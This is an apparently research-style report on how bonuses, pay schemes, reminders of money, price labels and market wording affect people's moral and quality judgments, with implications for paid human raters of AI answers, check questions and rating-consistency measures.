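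### A bonus for punishing unfairness

Neither the Swiss residents nor the Israeli parents were condemning anyone. The closest evidence on paying people to express moral disapproval comes from *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment* (Rai, 2022). Tage Rai, a researcher at UC San Diego, ran four online experiments with 1,495 adults in the United States to test whether payment affects people's willingness to act against someone who has behaved badly.

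One experiment was an economic game with real money. In such games, one player offers another a share of a sum, and an onlooker with no stake in the split can punish an unfair offer. Offering onlookers a bonus for punishing cut their willingness to punish nearly in half, whereas standard economics predicts that they would punish more often.

Rai also asked people to judge punishers in hypothetical cases of wrongdoing. Participants thought punishers who accepted payment had worse character, and found their punishments less morally acceptable. The onlookers in the game therefore had reason to worry about how others would see a paid punishment.

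A large enough payment restored participants' willingness to punish, as the inequality predicts. So did telling them that punishment still signals moral virtue when the punisher gets paid. This second result supports the reputation account in particular. If participants had held back because the bonus made them feel controlled, reassurance about their image probably wouldn't have helped. In UC San Diego's press release *Study Suggests People Hurt Other People to Signal Their Own Goodness*, Rai suggests that people may hesitate to profit from doing harm if they expect their peers to condemn them.

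If a developer pays raters a bonus for each answer they flag as harmful, some might flag too many to earn more money. Rai's results suggest that a small bonus could also make conscientious raters flag fewer, so as not to seem greedy. If both happened in the same group, the total number of flags might hardly change, even though different raters were producing them.

Rai's punishers, however, acted against another person, whereas a rater who flags a forged letter only lowers the score of a piece of text, so nobody is likely to think the rater cruel. The game also measured willingness to punish, and an onlooker who did not punish an unfair offer may still have thought it just as unfair. To find out whether a bonus changes the moral judgment itself, researchers would also have to ask participants to rate how unfair the offer was.

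Paying punishers also affects the people they punish. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found in nine experiments that people cooperate less when punishers have a profit motive. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that cooperation fell immediately and stayed lower even when the researchers arranged the punishments to support cooperation as well as possible. People distrusted the paid punishers and came to see the group's norms as a matter of self-interest.

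Participants did not foresee this. Those who stood to gain from cooperation still chose the conditions that paid punishers, and earned less as a result. A developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a bonus for finding harm must improve safety. The bonus would not itself lead the reward model to give the paid verdicts less weight, but users who heard about it might distrust them.

### Volunteers who worked longer for a bonus

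*Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) found no crowding out when payment depended on how well people did a job. For the experiment, the researchers recruited 2,280 Americans to a ten-minute online study that paid $2. They asked them to spend a few more minutes helping with a good cause, and 1,491 agreed.

The volunteers then learned that they would write a message to encourage donations to a food bank. Some would get nothing extra, while others would earn one cent for each point their message scored, up to $1, plus $10 if it was among the 20 best. The researchers also told the volunteers whether people or an AI system would score the messages.

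When people did the scoring, volunteers without a bonus spent an average of 294 seconds on the message, and those with a bonus spent about 42 seconds (14%) longer. When the AI system did the scoring, the bonus added about 26 seconds. The extra time alone doesn't prove that moral motivation survived, since the money could have more than made up for a loss. A better test is the volunteers' behavior where the bonus gave them no reason to make an effort. They could choose to write hashtags for the campaign and to donate part of their earnings to the charity. The bonus reduced neither the time they spent on hashtags nor the amount they donated.

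The messages did not clearly improve. Readers scored them only 0.7 points higher out of 100 when the writer had a bonus, with a standard error of 1.3. The experiment could hardly have detected a realistic gain, because writing time was only weakly related to quality. Based on the relationship Abel and colleagues report, 42 more seconds would add about half a point. Their *Pre-analysis Plan* listed message quality and donations as the main measures of effort and motivation, and writing time as exploratory, so the increase in time is weaker evidence than its statistical significance suggests.

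The volunteers had also agreed to help before they heard about any bonus, so the experiment can't show whether advertising one would have discouraged some of them, as compensation seems to have done in Switzerland. Even those without a bonus had earned $2 for taking part in the study, so nobody worked in an entirely unpaid setting.

Among volunteers with a bonus, those who expected an AI system to score their message spent 23 seconds less on it than those who expected people to, although this difference was only significant at the 10% level. The volunteers who gave food shortages a lower priority accounted for the drop, and the more committed ones showed no detectable change. Volunteers thought the AI system would be worse than people at recognising an effective message. If raters feel the same way about automatic checks on their work, a bonus that depends on those checks may motivate them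 less than the developer expects.

### What happens when donors get paid for blood

The largest body of evidence is on blood donation. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood might reduce the supply. Mellström and Johannesson tested this in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008) by offering some people in Sweden 50 kronor, about $7, to become donors. Of the women offered no payment, 52% were willing to donate, compared with 30% of those offered it. Payment had no significant effect on men.

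A third group could choose between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to charity. Mellström and Johannesson report that this option completely reversed the fall among women. It let them accept the offer without seeming to sell their blood, which again suggests that they cared about their reputation or how they saw themselves.

The form of the reward can also matter. *Do All Material Incentives for Prosocial Activities Backfire?* (2009) reports a survey of 467 donors in an Italian town. A substantial share said they would stop donating if they received a small amount of cash, but the survey found no such effect for a voucher.

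*Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) combined experiments on real donations, with 93,328 participants in total, and found that incentives had no significant effect on how many people gave blood. The best estimate was a 22% increase in the odds of donating, with a 95% confidence interval from a 9% decrease to a 63% increase. On average, incentives are therefore unlikely to cause a fall nearly as large as the one among the Swedish women, though they may in particular groups.

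In a field experiment with more than 10,000 previous blood donors, Goette and Stutzer found that offering lottery tickets raised donations, especially among less motivated donors, and that donations didn't drop after the experiment. Offering a free cholesterol test had no discernible effect.

*Small Quasi-Cash Rewards* (Bruers, Ooghe and Schokkaert, 2025) describes a long field trial with the Belgian Red Cross in Flanders. Donors normally received two thank-you coupons, each worth €1.50, for giving plasma, the liquid part of blood. Adding a third increased monthly plasma donations by 7.1%. Answers to a separate survey suggested that people might want to return the favour, or might see the coupon as a sign that the Red Cross needed more plasma. An offer can therefore suggest that help is needed as well as that there is a danger, which may be one reason why a few euros worked better in Belgium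 than thousands of dollars did in Switzerland.

The extra coupon also reduced ordinary blood donations at the centres by 3.3% a month. Some donors may have switched to the better-rewarded kind. Similarly, if a developer paid raters extra to find harmful answers, they might spend less time checking oven temperatures. A developer who saw only the safety ratings would not notice the change.

In a World Bank blog post, the economist Mario Macis argues that the evidence for crowding out came mostly from surveys and artificial laboratory situations, and that large field studies of real donations refute it. Surveys with imaginary payments may well exaggerate the effect. But the day-care research found a backfire in the field and none in the survey. Field evidence deserves more weight in both cases, and it supports crowding out for day care but not for donations.

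Payment can also change who takes part. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* cites research in which people who responded more to economic incentives were more likely to report behaviour or illnesses that would disqualify them as donors. A bonus for flagging harm could similarly attract raters who care more about the bonus than about getting the verdict right, even if it didn't change the motives of existing raters.

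### Paying for a verdict and paying for work

The size of a payment can't explain all these results. Small sums discouraged Rai's onlookers and the Swedish women, and a larger one brought the onlookers back. But a coupon worth €1.50 attracted plasma donors, and $8,700 did not persuade Swiss residents. A developer therefore can't assume that a bonus is harmless because of its size, whether large or small.

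What the person has to do for the money seems more important. Rai's onlookers earned their bonus only by condemning someone, and the Swiss residents would have received theirs for accepting something many of them disliked. In both cases, people had to take one side of a moral question to get the money. Abel and colleagues rewarded volunteers for writing well for a cause they had already agreed to help. Paid blood donation falls in between, because donors are paid for the good deed itself but don't have to change a moral judgment.

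Most raters of AI answers earn a flat rate for their time, not a bonus for condemning answers. A rater on $15 an hour earns the same for calling the forged letter harmful as for calling it acceptable, so nobody has reason to think the rater condemned it for the money. Flat pay could still make the work feel like a job rather than a public service, but the evidence that payment suppresses moral disapproval doesn't directly apply to flat pay. A bonus for accuracy is closer to the volunteers' bonus, unless raters think the developer counts only one verdict on harmful answers as accurate.

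Raters have less reputation to lose than players in a game where others may wonder why someone chose to punish. A rater usually works alone, and the employer who sees the verdicts already knows about the pay. Raters can still lose self-respect, and a bonus could look worse if a developer published ratings under the raters' names.

This way of sorting the cases is plausible but untested, since no study varied all three features separately and the studies also differ in country, task and method. None compared how the same payment affects moral judgments and judgments of quality. If the reputation account is right, these effects should differ, because a rater might look greedy for earning ten cents by denouncing a fraud but not by spotting a wrong oven temperature.

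A developer could test this by paying all raters the same hourly rate and giving a random half an extra ten cents for each flaw they flag. Suppose raters without the bonus flag 90% of forged letters and 90% of wrong temperatures, while raters with it flag 80% and 95%. The bonus would then have lowered detection of ethical flaws by 10 percentage points and raised detection of quality flaws by 5, a difference of 15 points. The test should also include genuine letters and correct recipes, to catch raters who flag everything for the money.

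## Paid raters of AI answers

Companies have paid people to judge AI answers for years, and from June 2025 a start-up called Yupp also paid the users of its chatbot site. The effect of this pay on their judgments is harder to determine. Two experiments offered bonuses for accurate labels, but both also paid everyone a base rate, so neither can show whether paid raters judge harmful answers differently from unpaid ones.

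### Paying users to choose

Yupp users asked a question, saw answers from several AI models side by side, picked the best one and gave reasons, such as better style. According to Bankless, a question normally cost 50 credits. Users received some credits when they signed up and earned more by giving feedback. They could spend the credits on more questions or cash them out through services such as PayPal.

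Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* reports that Yupp could afford this because it sold the feedback to AI companies, with users' names removed. Yupp also ranked the models on a public leaderboard. The University of Waterloo's *From the lab to the marketplace*, a profile of Yupp's chief scientist, reports that the company had raised more than $33 million and hoped to help AI developers improve their models.

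When Yupp launched, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that better feedback would earn more credits. But users received their credits through a kind of digital scratch card, and Tom's Guide warned that equally useful pieces of feedback could earn very different amounts. Careful users would have found it hard to tell whether they earned more on average. It is unclear how Yupp recognised good feedback or caught people who clicked at random for the credits. An answer key would have been little help, because users wrote their own questions.

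In spring 2026 Yupp's founder, Pankaj Gupta, announced that the company was closing. The newsletter Failory reported that Yupp had 1.3 million users and recorded millions of preferences a month. It took a new feature called "Help Me Choose" as a sign that people were tired of comparing answers. TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why* reports that Gupta blamed weak product-market fit, meaning too few customers wanted what the company was selling. In his post, which Infinity Compliance quotes, he wrote that Yupp would return its remaining money to investors. His explanation for the closure doesn't show whether Yupp's paid users were good judges of AI answers.

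Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, collects similar judgments without paying cash. Asplund reports in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that 5 million people a month compare answers there, attracted by the chance to try unreleased models. Arena sells the resulting rankings and analysis to AI companies, and Asplund estimates that these sales were bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026.

The unpaid site, Arena, is thriving and the paid one has closed, which doesn't show that unpaid judgments are better. AI companies may buy Arena's rankings because they are well known, and Arena does reward its visitors with early access. The two sites also attracted different people, who asked different questions. Testing whether pay changes verdicts on harmful answers would require showing everyone the same pairs of answers and choosing at random who gets paid.

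### The argument that pay erodes quality

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, argue that AI developers rely too much on money. In their account, people on paid platforms start with some interest in the work, but pay gradually crowds it out. Developers respond by raising pay and supervising more closely. Workers then try to finish as fast as possible, sometimes by having a chatbot do the task. Santy and colleagues would prefer developers to create tasks that people enjoy, such as games, and to use payment sparingly.

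One example of how rewards can backfire is a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Some children knew in advance that they would get a reward, some got one as a surprise, and some got nothing. Once the rewards had ended, the children who had expected one spent less of their free time drawing than the others. Their drawings were also rated slightly worse.

Most paid raters probably wouldn't check oven temperatures for fun, so they have less interest to lose than these children did, and unlike the children, they keep getting paid for as long as they work. The experiment is more relevant to people who would have given their opinion without pay, such as Arena's visitors. It might also apply to raters who care about preventing fraud, in which case pay could harm their judgments of the forged letter more than their judgments of the recipe.

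Santy and colleagues also contrast paid platforms with Wikipedia and Reddit, where people produce valuable writing without pay. But people on those sites choose their own topics and belong to a community, whereas paid platforms often split work into tasks that take seconds, which Santy and colleagues themselves argue erodes motivation. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of dull work.

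Paid workers' use of chatbots is a problem for AI data, but it doesn't show that pay has destroyed their motivation. Someone paid by the task can earn more per hour by taking shortcuts, even if they never had any interest in the work. The evidence that pay reduces people's interest, and that this makes their data worse, comes mostly from outside AI. It's a reasonable hypothesis about raters, but it still needs to be tested.

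### A bonus for labelling photographs

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) report an experiment in which extra pay slightly improved data labelling. The 307 participants sorted 100 photographs of building entrances by whether the entrance was barrier-free for a wheelchair user. They did not judge AI answers, and the task had no obvious moral side.

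The researchers randomly gave people one of three sets of instructions. The vaguest asked only whether someone in a wheelchair could get in without help, another gave incomplete rules, and the most detailed gave rules such as that a ramp must have a handrail. Everyone earned £4.50, and about half could also earn a £3 bonus if they were right on at least eight of ten photographs picked at random from their work.

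People with the bonus labelled 80.1% of the photographs correctly, while those without it labelled 78.2% correctly. The bonus group also spent 27% longer on each photograph. The instructions made a much larger difference to accuracy, which was 85.6% with full rules, 76.8% with incomplete rules and 74.9% with the vague instruction. The bonus made a statistically significant difference only for people with full rules, who reached 86.7% with it.

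The bonus was large enough to make extra care worthwhile. Someone who was right 75% of the time had a 53% chance of earning it, and raising their accuracy to 85% would have increased that chance to 82%, a gain worth almost 90p on average. But with the vague instruction, people may not have known how to improve. The researchers had marked the photographs according to the full rules, so anyone who thought a ramp without a handrail was good enough got the answer wrong, however carefully they looked.

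A developer that offers a bonus for accurate judgments of harm could run into the same problem. The instruction "Choose the safer answer" is vague, and raters who spend more time on it may only become more confident in their own interpretation. If the developer then explains what it counts as harmful, accuracy will probably rise, but partly because raters adopt the developer's view.

People with the vague instruction also missed barriers more often than they reported barriers that weren't there. They were right about only 60% of the entrances with a barrier, compared with at least 86% of those without one. Full rules raised accuracy on entrances with a barrier to 76%. An average accuracy score could similarly hide that raters overlook harm much more often than they report harm that isn't there.

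Laux and colleagues assumed that their task was too boring for payment to reduce people's interest in it. The reviews they cite consistently find that financial incentives improve uninteresting work, but their findings on interesting work conflict. The experiment is therefore good evidence about routine labelling, and perhaps about judging AI answers on mundane matters such as oven temperatures, but weak evidence about judgments that people care about.

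### Questions with known answers

Paying a bonus for accuracy requires a way to measure it. One common method is to hide a few questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* tested two kinds of hidden question on 90 raters, who chose the safer AI answer in each of nine pairs. Each rater earned £1, plus 50p for getting both hidden questions right.

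For half the raters, the check questions looked like all the others. They were the two pairs of answers for which one reward model's predictions were most confident, and a second model, trained on the same dataset, gave one answer in each pair a more than 99.99% chance of being preferred. The other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer for the bonus. Surveys often use instructions like this to catch people who aren't reading.

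| Type of check question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Named the answer to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions seem better for finding careful raters, but the two gaps differ by only about 0.3 of a question per rater. All the raters could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the money made anyone more careful.

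The instructions could also have penalised conscientious raters. In one of the paper's check questions, a user asks how to make an ex feel bad on social media. The first answer discourages this and the second explains how to do it. Under the added instruction, raters had to select the second answer to get the bonus, although their task was to choose the safer one. A rater who stuck to the task would have failed the check and lost 50p. This resembles offering money for approval of the forged letter, though most raters probably saw it as a test of attention rather than a bribe. If some did refuse, the group that failed included careful people, which would help explain the smaller gap.

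Check questions can also encourage raters to do just enough to pass. *Golden Questions* proves that, with an all-or-nothing bonus, the gap between the developer's actual and ideal results shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of check questions. Going from 10 to 100 questions would reduce the gap by a factor of about 4.5. If the developer instead paid raters in proportion to their average score on the checks, the same increase would reduce the gap tenfold, but the developer would have less control over their effort.

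### Why contested questions make poor checks

A simple model from the same paper helps explain why some judgments are hard to check. Suppose a rater judges a fraction θ of the pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. If a careful rater gives the expected answer with probability p, the chance that this rater gets a check question right is

θ × p + (1 − θ) × ½

A completely careful rater therefore does better than a random clicker by p − ½. For the oven temperature, p might be 0.99, so the difference is 49 percentage points. For a question that splits people 60 to 40, such as whether a chatbot should help write a cruel joke about a politician, the difference is only 10 points.

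With two check questions, as in the experiment, a careful rater would pass both oven-type checks 98% of the time but two divided questions only 36% of the time. A random clicker would pass two divided questions 25% of the time. A bonus based on the divided questions would mostly reward raters for agreeing with the developer. Raters in the minority could lose money for an honest answer, and some would learn to give the expected one. The developer would then see more agreement and might mistake it for better work.

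This problem comes from disagreement, not from ethics as such. Nearly everyone would refuse to forge the bank's letter, so that pair would make a good check question, but a choice between two prose styles would not. However, a developer who uses only clear cases can't assume that a rater who passes them is also careful with difficult ones. Even the seven ordinary pairs in the experiment, which the researchers chose for their clear answers, included one in which both answers helped a user shame a political opponent.

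Letting a reward model choose the checks adds another difficulty, because the model was trained on earlier raters' choices. If new raters earn a bonus for matching the model, and the developer trains the next reward model on those raters' choices, any mistake the earlier raters shared will be hard to correct. On most of the six datasets the researchers examined, the model agreed with people on more than 90% of the pairs where its confidence was highest, but the researchers suggest having human experts review its selection.

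### Asking the same question twice

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes checking raters against their own earlier ratings instead of an expert's. If a rater sees the same pair of AI answers twice, some time apart, the developer can compare the two ratings without deciding which is right.

This works well when people disagree but each has a firm view, and badly when individuals are undecided. The table applies the same simple model to both cases and assumes that an undecided rater makes a fresh choice each time.

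| Question | A careful rater passes two checks | A careful rater gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Oven temperature (99% give the expected answer) | 98% | 98% |
| Divided question, each rater has a firm view | 36% | 100% |
| Divided question, each rater is undecided | 36% | 52% |
| Any question, random clicker | 25% | 50% |

A careful but undecided rater looks almost the same as someone clicking at random on either test. A lazy rater can also look perfect on the second test by always choosing the longer answer.

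Repeating questions isn't very expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. They estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats for each rater.

### How stable are judgments of harm?

How useful such repeats are for safety data depends on whether people have firm views about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Rating a request for a forged letter is a different task from comparing two answers to it, such as the letter and a refusal.

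They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means a person's scores for prompts on one theme were no more alike than scores picked at random from all their ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the person gave prompts on that theme similar scores. Comparing each person's scores with their own other scores keeps people who use the whole scale from looking unreliable for that reason alone.

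The less consistent half of the raters were also more lenient. Their average harm score was 13.2 points lower than the more consistent half's, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings add random noise and also bias the overall verdict towards "harmless". Their abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of removing the inconsistent raters, but this is the difference between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

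They then simulated a small project by drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with draws from all raters, 17 prompts changed verdict when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and 11 did when all five came from the less consistent half. The paper's headline figure is that removing inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of verdicts, but this seems to add both counts together, since their total of 28 is about 18.6% of 150 prompts, whereas 17 would be 18.6% of only 91. If there were 150 prompts, removing the inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of the verdicts.

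Raters who read carefully may also get a higher inconsistency ratio. Suppose a fraud theme contains two requests for forged bank letters and three questions about how to recognise one. A rater who reacts only to the topic scores all five at 80. Another scores the requests 90 and the questions 10. The second rater judges more sensibly but gets a much higher inconsistency ratio and a lower average harm score (42 instead of 80). PluriHarms does contain prompts with a protective purpose, including one from someone who wants to avoid the risk of injury and asks which household items people use to injure themselves. Some of the apparent link between inconsistency and leniency could therefore come from raters who noticed such differences.

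Other results in the paper are stronger evidence that harm ratings are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and another version of it 0. Because there were only three pairs, the percentage could be quite different for prompts on other subjects.

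Judgments of quality can be unstable too. In PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations with chatbots, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases can't be used to tell whether ethical judgments are less stable than others.

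These results don't show that money made the ratings unstable. The researchers didn't compare raters on different pay, and a rater's income hardly helped to predict inconsistency. Their other measures, including age, education and politics, were little better, so a developer couldn't fix the inconsistency by hiring a particular kind of person.

A developer could still introduce a bias through how it awards bonuses. If it used the inconsistency ratio to decide who got a bonus or kept their job, stricter raters would be more likely to stay. The average harm score would then rise even if no rater changed their mind about any prompt. Rewarding raters for giving the same verdict on two identical prompts would be safer, because it wouldn't penalise them for distinguishing a request to forge a bank's letter from a request to recognise a forged one.

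## Reminders of money, price labels and market settings

A rating page can remind people of money without asking them to name a price or paying them a bonus. It might show a picture of banknotes, label one answer "Premium" or tell the rater to think like a customer. The picture is only a reminder of money, whereas the label suggests that the answer is of higher quality and the instruction suggests which standards to apply. Almost all the research on such cues comes from outside AI.

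### Banknotes on the screen

Psychologists call an incidental reminder of this kind a prime. *The Psychological Consequences of Money* (Vohs, Mead and Goode, 2006) reported nine experiments with money primes. In several, participants rearranged jumbled words into phrases. Half the phrases were about money for one group, such as "a high-paying salary", and none were for the other. Other experiments used a screensaver of floating banknotes or a pile of Monopoly money.

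Participants reminded of money were less helpful. They spent 67 seconds explaining a task to a confused stranger, while the other group spent 148 seconds. They also gave less of their $2 payment to a student fund, $0.77 compared with $1.34. That gap is 0.64 standard deviations of the donations, which is a large effect for such a slight cue. Vohs and colleagues think money makes people feel self-sufficient, so they neither ask for help nor offer it. A rater in that state might care less about other people.

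Caruso, Vohs and colleagues (2013) extended the idea to people's views of right and wrong in *Mere Exposure to Money Increases Endorsement of Free-Market Systems and Social Inequality*. Thirty adults read on-screen instructions over either a faint picture of $100 bills or a blurred version of it. Those who saw the bills agreed more strongly that American society is fair (4.96 versus 3.99 on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 0.80). Money primes also strengthened the belief that victims deserve their fate (effect size 0.44) and support for some groups dominating others (0.51).

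Their last experiment is the most relevant to sacred values. Visitors to a Chicago museum compared the existing American system for allocating kidneys with a free market in organs. Americans who had seen the banknotes favoured the market more than other Americans did, but the banknotes had the opposite effect on visitors from other countries. Selling body parts was one of the taboo deals that outraged Tetlock and colleagues' students, so this result suggests that a picture of money can weaken a taboo. Kouchaki, Smith-Crowe and colleagues (2013), in *Seeing green*, similarly reported that money primes made people more likely to behave unethically.

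### Repeating the experiments

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with the faint banknotes on 6,333 people in 36 samples. The effect size was −0.02, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.04, and only one sample produced a significant result. Rohrer, Pashler and Harris (2015), in *Do subtle reminders of money change people's political views?*, repeated four of Caruso and colleagues' tests, though not the one on the organ market, with large samples and found an average effect of 0.03. They also learned that Caruso and colleagues had left several null results out of their article.

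Vohs replied that the participants might explain the difference, since many in the original experiments came from the University of Chicago, which is famous for its economists. Vohs also counted 165 experiments on money priming. Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks (2016), in *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects*, objected that a count of successes means little if researchers tend not to report failures. In the two papers that began this research, 86% of the results were significant, though Vadillo and colleagues estimated that experiments of that size should have detected a typical effect only about 55% of the time.

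*A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming* (Lodder, Ong and colleagues, 2019) combined 246 experiments, about 100 of them unpublished. Researchers had preregistered 47 of the 246, meaning they recorded their plans in advance, which left them less freedom to pick out favourable results.

| Experiments | Number | Average effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 246 | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.36 |
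| Published | 146 | 0.42 | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Unpublished | about 100 | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| Preregistered | 47 | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |

Part of the gap between the preregistered experiments and the rest may come from what they measured. Of the 47 preregistered experiments, 38 asked whether people thought their society was fair, and only one measured behaviour. The experiments on helping and unethical behaviour have therefore had much less scrutiny than the political ones. The largest effects came from laboratory experiments in which people handled money and researchers then observed their behaviour. After a correction for publication bias, the average effect in those experiments was 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 1.46. Their setting also differs from rating AI answers, because raters don't handle money before they start work.

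Among the frequently studied outcomes, only product evaluations still showed a significant effect after the correction (0.34, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.52). Judging a chatbot's answer is more like judging a product than like helping a stranger. But the estimate comes from at most seven experiments. Lodder and colleagues also counted an effect as positive whenever it went the way the researchers had predicted, so the figure doesn't mean that money makes products look better. If the effect holds up, reminders of money could disturb judgments of quality more than judgments of ethics, the opposite of what one would expect from the work on taboo trade-offs.

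### Mice, markets and defective goods

A market does more than remind people of money, because they have to bargain with each other. Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, let participants in Bonn choose between receiving money and saving a mouse's life. When people decided alone, 45.9% accepted €10 and let the mouse die. When sellers who each had charge of a mouse could bargain with a buyer, 72.2% accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, 75.9% did. For ordinary consumer goods, it made little difference whether people decided alone or traded.

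That contrast between a moral good and a neutral one has the same form as the interaction this report examines, but it concerns trading rather than money, since people who decided alone were offered money too. Sellers could also trade over ten rounds, while people deciding alone chose once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023) reproduced the original difference but concluded from further conditions that repetition, not the market, had caused it. Raters normally make repeated judgments, so someone who judges hundreds of requests for forged letters may grow less strict even if money is never mentioned.

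For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to propose experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally, and ran 45 of them with 18,123 participants. On average, competition had a very small harmful effect, about 0.09 standard deviations. The results varied between designs by more than chance would explain, so a single striking experiment is a poor guide to the general effect.

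Raters' instructions may use market language, even though raters don't normally bargain or compete over a verdict. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2024) tested such language on 453 people in Toulouse. Participants made 20 choices in a row between leaving their own and another person's payments unchanged and gaining at the other person's expense. In one of the harshest cases, a participant could gain 25 cents by costing the other person about €5.38.

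The options were called X and Y in the neutral version and "Not Sell" and "Sell" in the market version, where participants also read that they were selling a defective good. The payments were the same in both versions. Participants who knew only that they were the one deciding made 8.9 selfish choices out of 20 with the neutral wording and 11.7 with the market wording, a rise of 14 percentage points.

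The market wording had a weaker effect when the instructions pointed out that each person was equally likely to end up in either role. The difference was then 3 points between groups that saw only one wording, which was not clearly distinguishable from chance, and a highly significant 7 points among people who saw both. Thinking about being on the losing side seems to limit the effect of the market wording but may not remove it.

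Both versions involved real money, so the money itself can't explain the difference. Participants may have felt that a seller has less duty to a buyer than one person has to another. Other experiments on wording have had mixed results. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite one in which people cooperated more when a game was called the "community game" than when the same game was called the "Wall Street game", and others that found little or no effect.

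For raters, the nearest equivalent would be an instruction to judge answers "as a paying customer". In the letter pair, the customer is the user who wants the forgery, so a rater who takes his side has a reason to mark the refusal down. An instruction to consider everyone the answer affects, including the grandmother, might counteract this, though the Toulouse participants, unlike raters, had their own money at stake when they divided it.

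### "Free", "paid" and "sponsored"

Price labels are more plausible influences on judgment than pictures of money, because a price can carry information about quality. Expensive things are often better, so people who can't judge quality directly may reasonably use the price as a clue.

Shiv, Carmon and Ariely (2005), in *Placebo Effects of Marketing Actions*, found that price can even change how well a product works. Participants drank an energy drink that was supposed to improve mental performance, priced at either the regular $1.89 or a discounted $0.89. Those who got the discount then solved fewer puzzles, although the drink was the same.

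Later tests with other products had mostly similar results. In *Commercial Features of Placebo and Therapeutic Efficacy*, Waber, Shiv and colleagues (2008) gave 82 people electric shocks before and after a dummy painkiller, and compared how much equally strong shocks hurt. Reported pain fell for 85% of those who believed the pill cost $2.50 and 61% of those who believed its price had been cut to 10 cents. In *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, Werner and colleagues (2021) found that overstating the price of a cheap wine made it seem more pleasant, but understating the price of an expensive one didn't make it seem less so.

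Pain and taste are private experiences, so nobody can look up the right answer. A rater can check that 180 °C is 356 °F, so a "Premium" label shouldn't improve the rating of an answer of 324 °F. The label could matter more for a long medical answer that the rater can't verify, or for two equally correct answers in different styles. Price doesn't indicate how much harm a forged letter does, but a "paid" label might lead some raters to feel that the user is entitled to what he asked for.

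A "sponsored" label works differently, because it tells people about the motive behind an answer. The closest evidence is another experiment by Klein and colleagues, in which people rated how much they agreed with a quotation attributed to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. Agreement was 0.32 standard deviations higher when the quotation was attributed to Washington. These were largely the same participants who had not been swayed by the picture of banknotes, so the test could detect the influence of a cue that told people something relevant. However, an advertiser's name is a milder cue than bin Laden's, and the effect was less consistent outside the United States.

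In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, flattering and unflattering descriptions of an AI model changed how people rated its intelligence, but those descriptions contained direct claims about quality. As of late 2026, it is hard to find published experiments that show people an identical AI answer and vary only whether it is labelled "free", "paid" or "sponsored".

Comparing answers from real free and paid services can't fill this gap, because the answers themselves differ. In *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) generated 1,320 simulated health conversations with three OpenAI models, ranging from one available to free users until February 2026 to the paid flagship. The more capable models gave longer, more readable but colder answers. Someone might therefore prefer the paid answer for its length or the free answer for its warmth. Scherr assessed the answers with software rather than people,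 so the audit doesn't show which of these differences people care about.

### What would survive in a comparison of two answers

How much a background cue matters depends partly on whether it affects both answers in a pair. Suppose two answers are equally good, and raters' impressions of each vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If a label marking one answer as coming from a paid service raises raters' impression of it by 0.3, they will pick that answer about 58% of the time instead of 50%. If the same label appears on both answers, the increases cancel out and the picks stay even. A reward model trained on pairs with only one labelled answer could learn to favour the paid service's style. Hiding the labels would prevent this and has no downside.

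A cue that changes how much raters care about harm doesn't cancel in this way, even if it appears behind both answers. If a picture of money made raters more selfish, it would weaken their preference for the answer that refuses to forge the letter. But the preregistered estimate for such pictures is close to zero, and an effect of 0.02 would change an even split to about 50.6%, so a developer has little reason to worry about a dollar sign in the corner of the page. Developers should be more careful with market wording, since a shift like the 14 points in Toulouse could change many verdicts on borderline requests.

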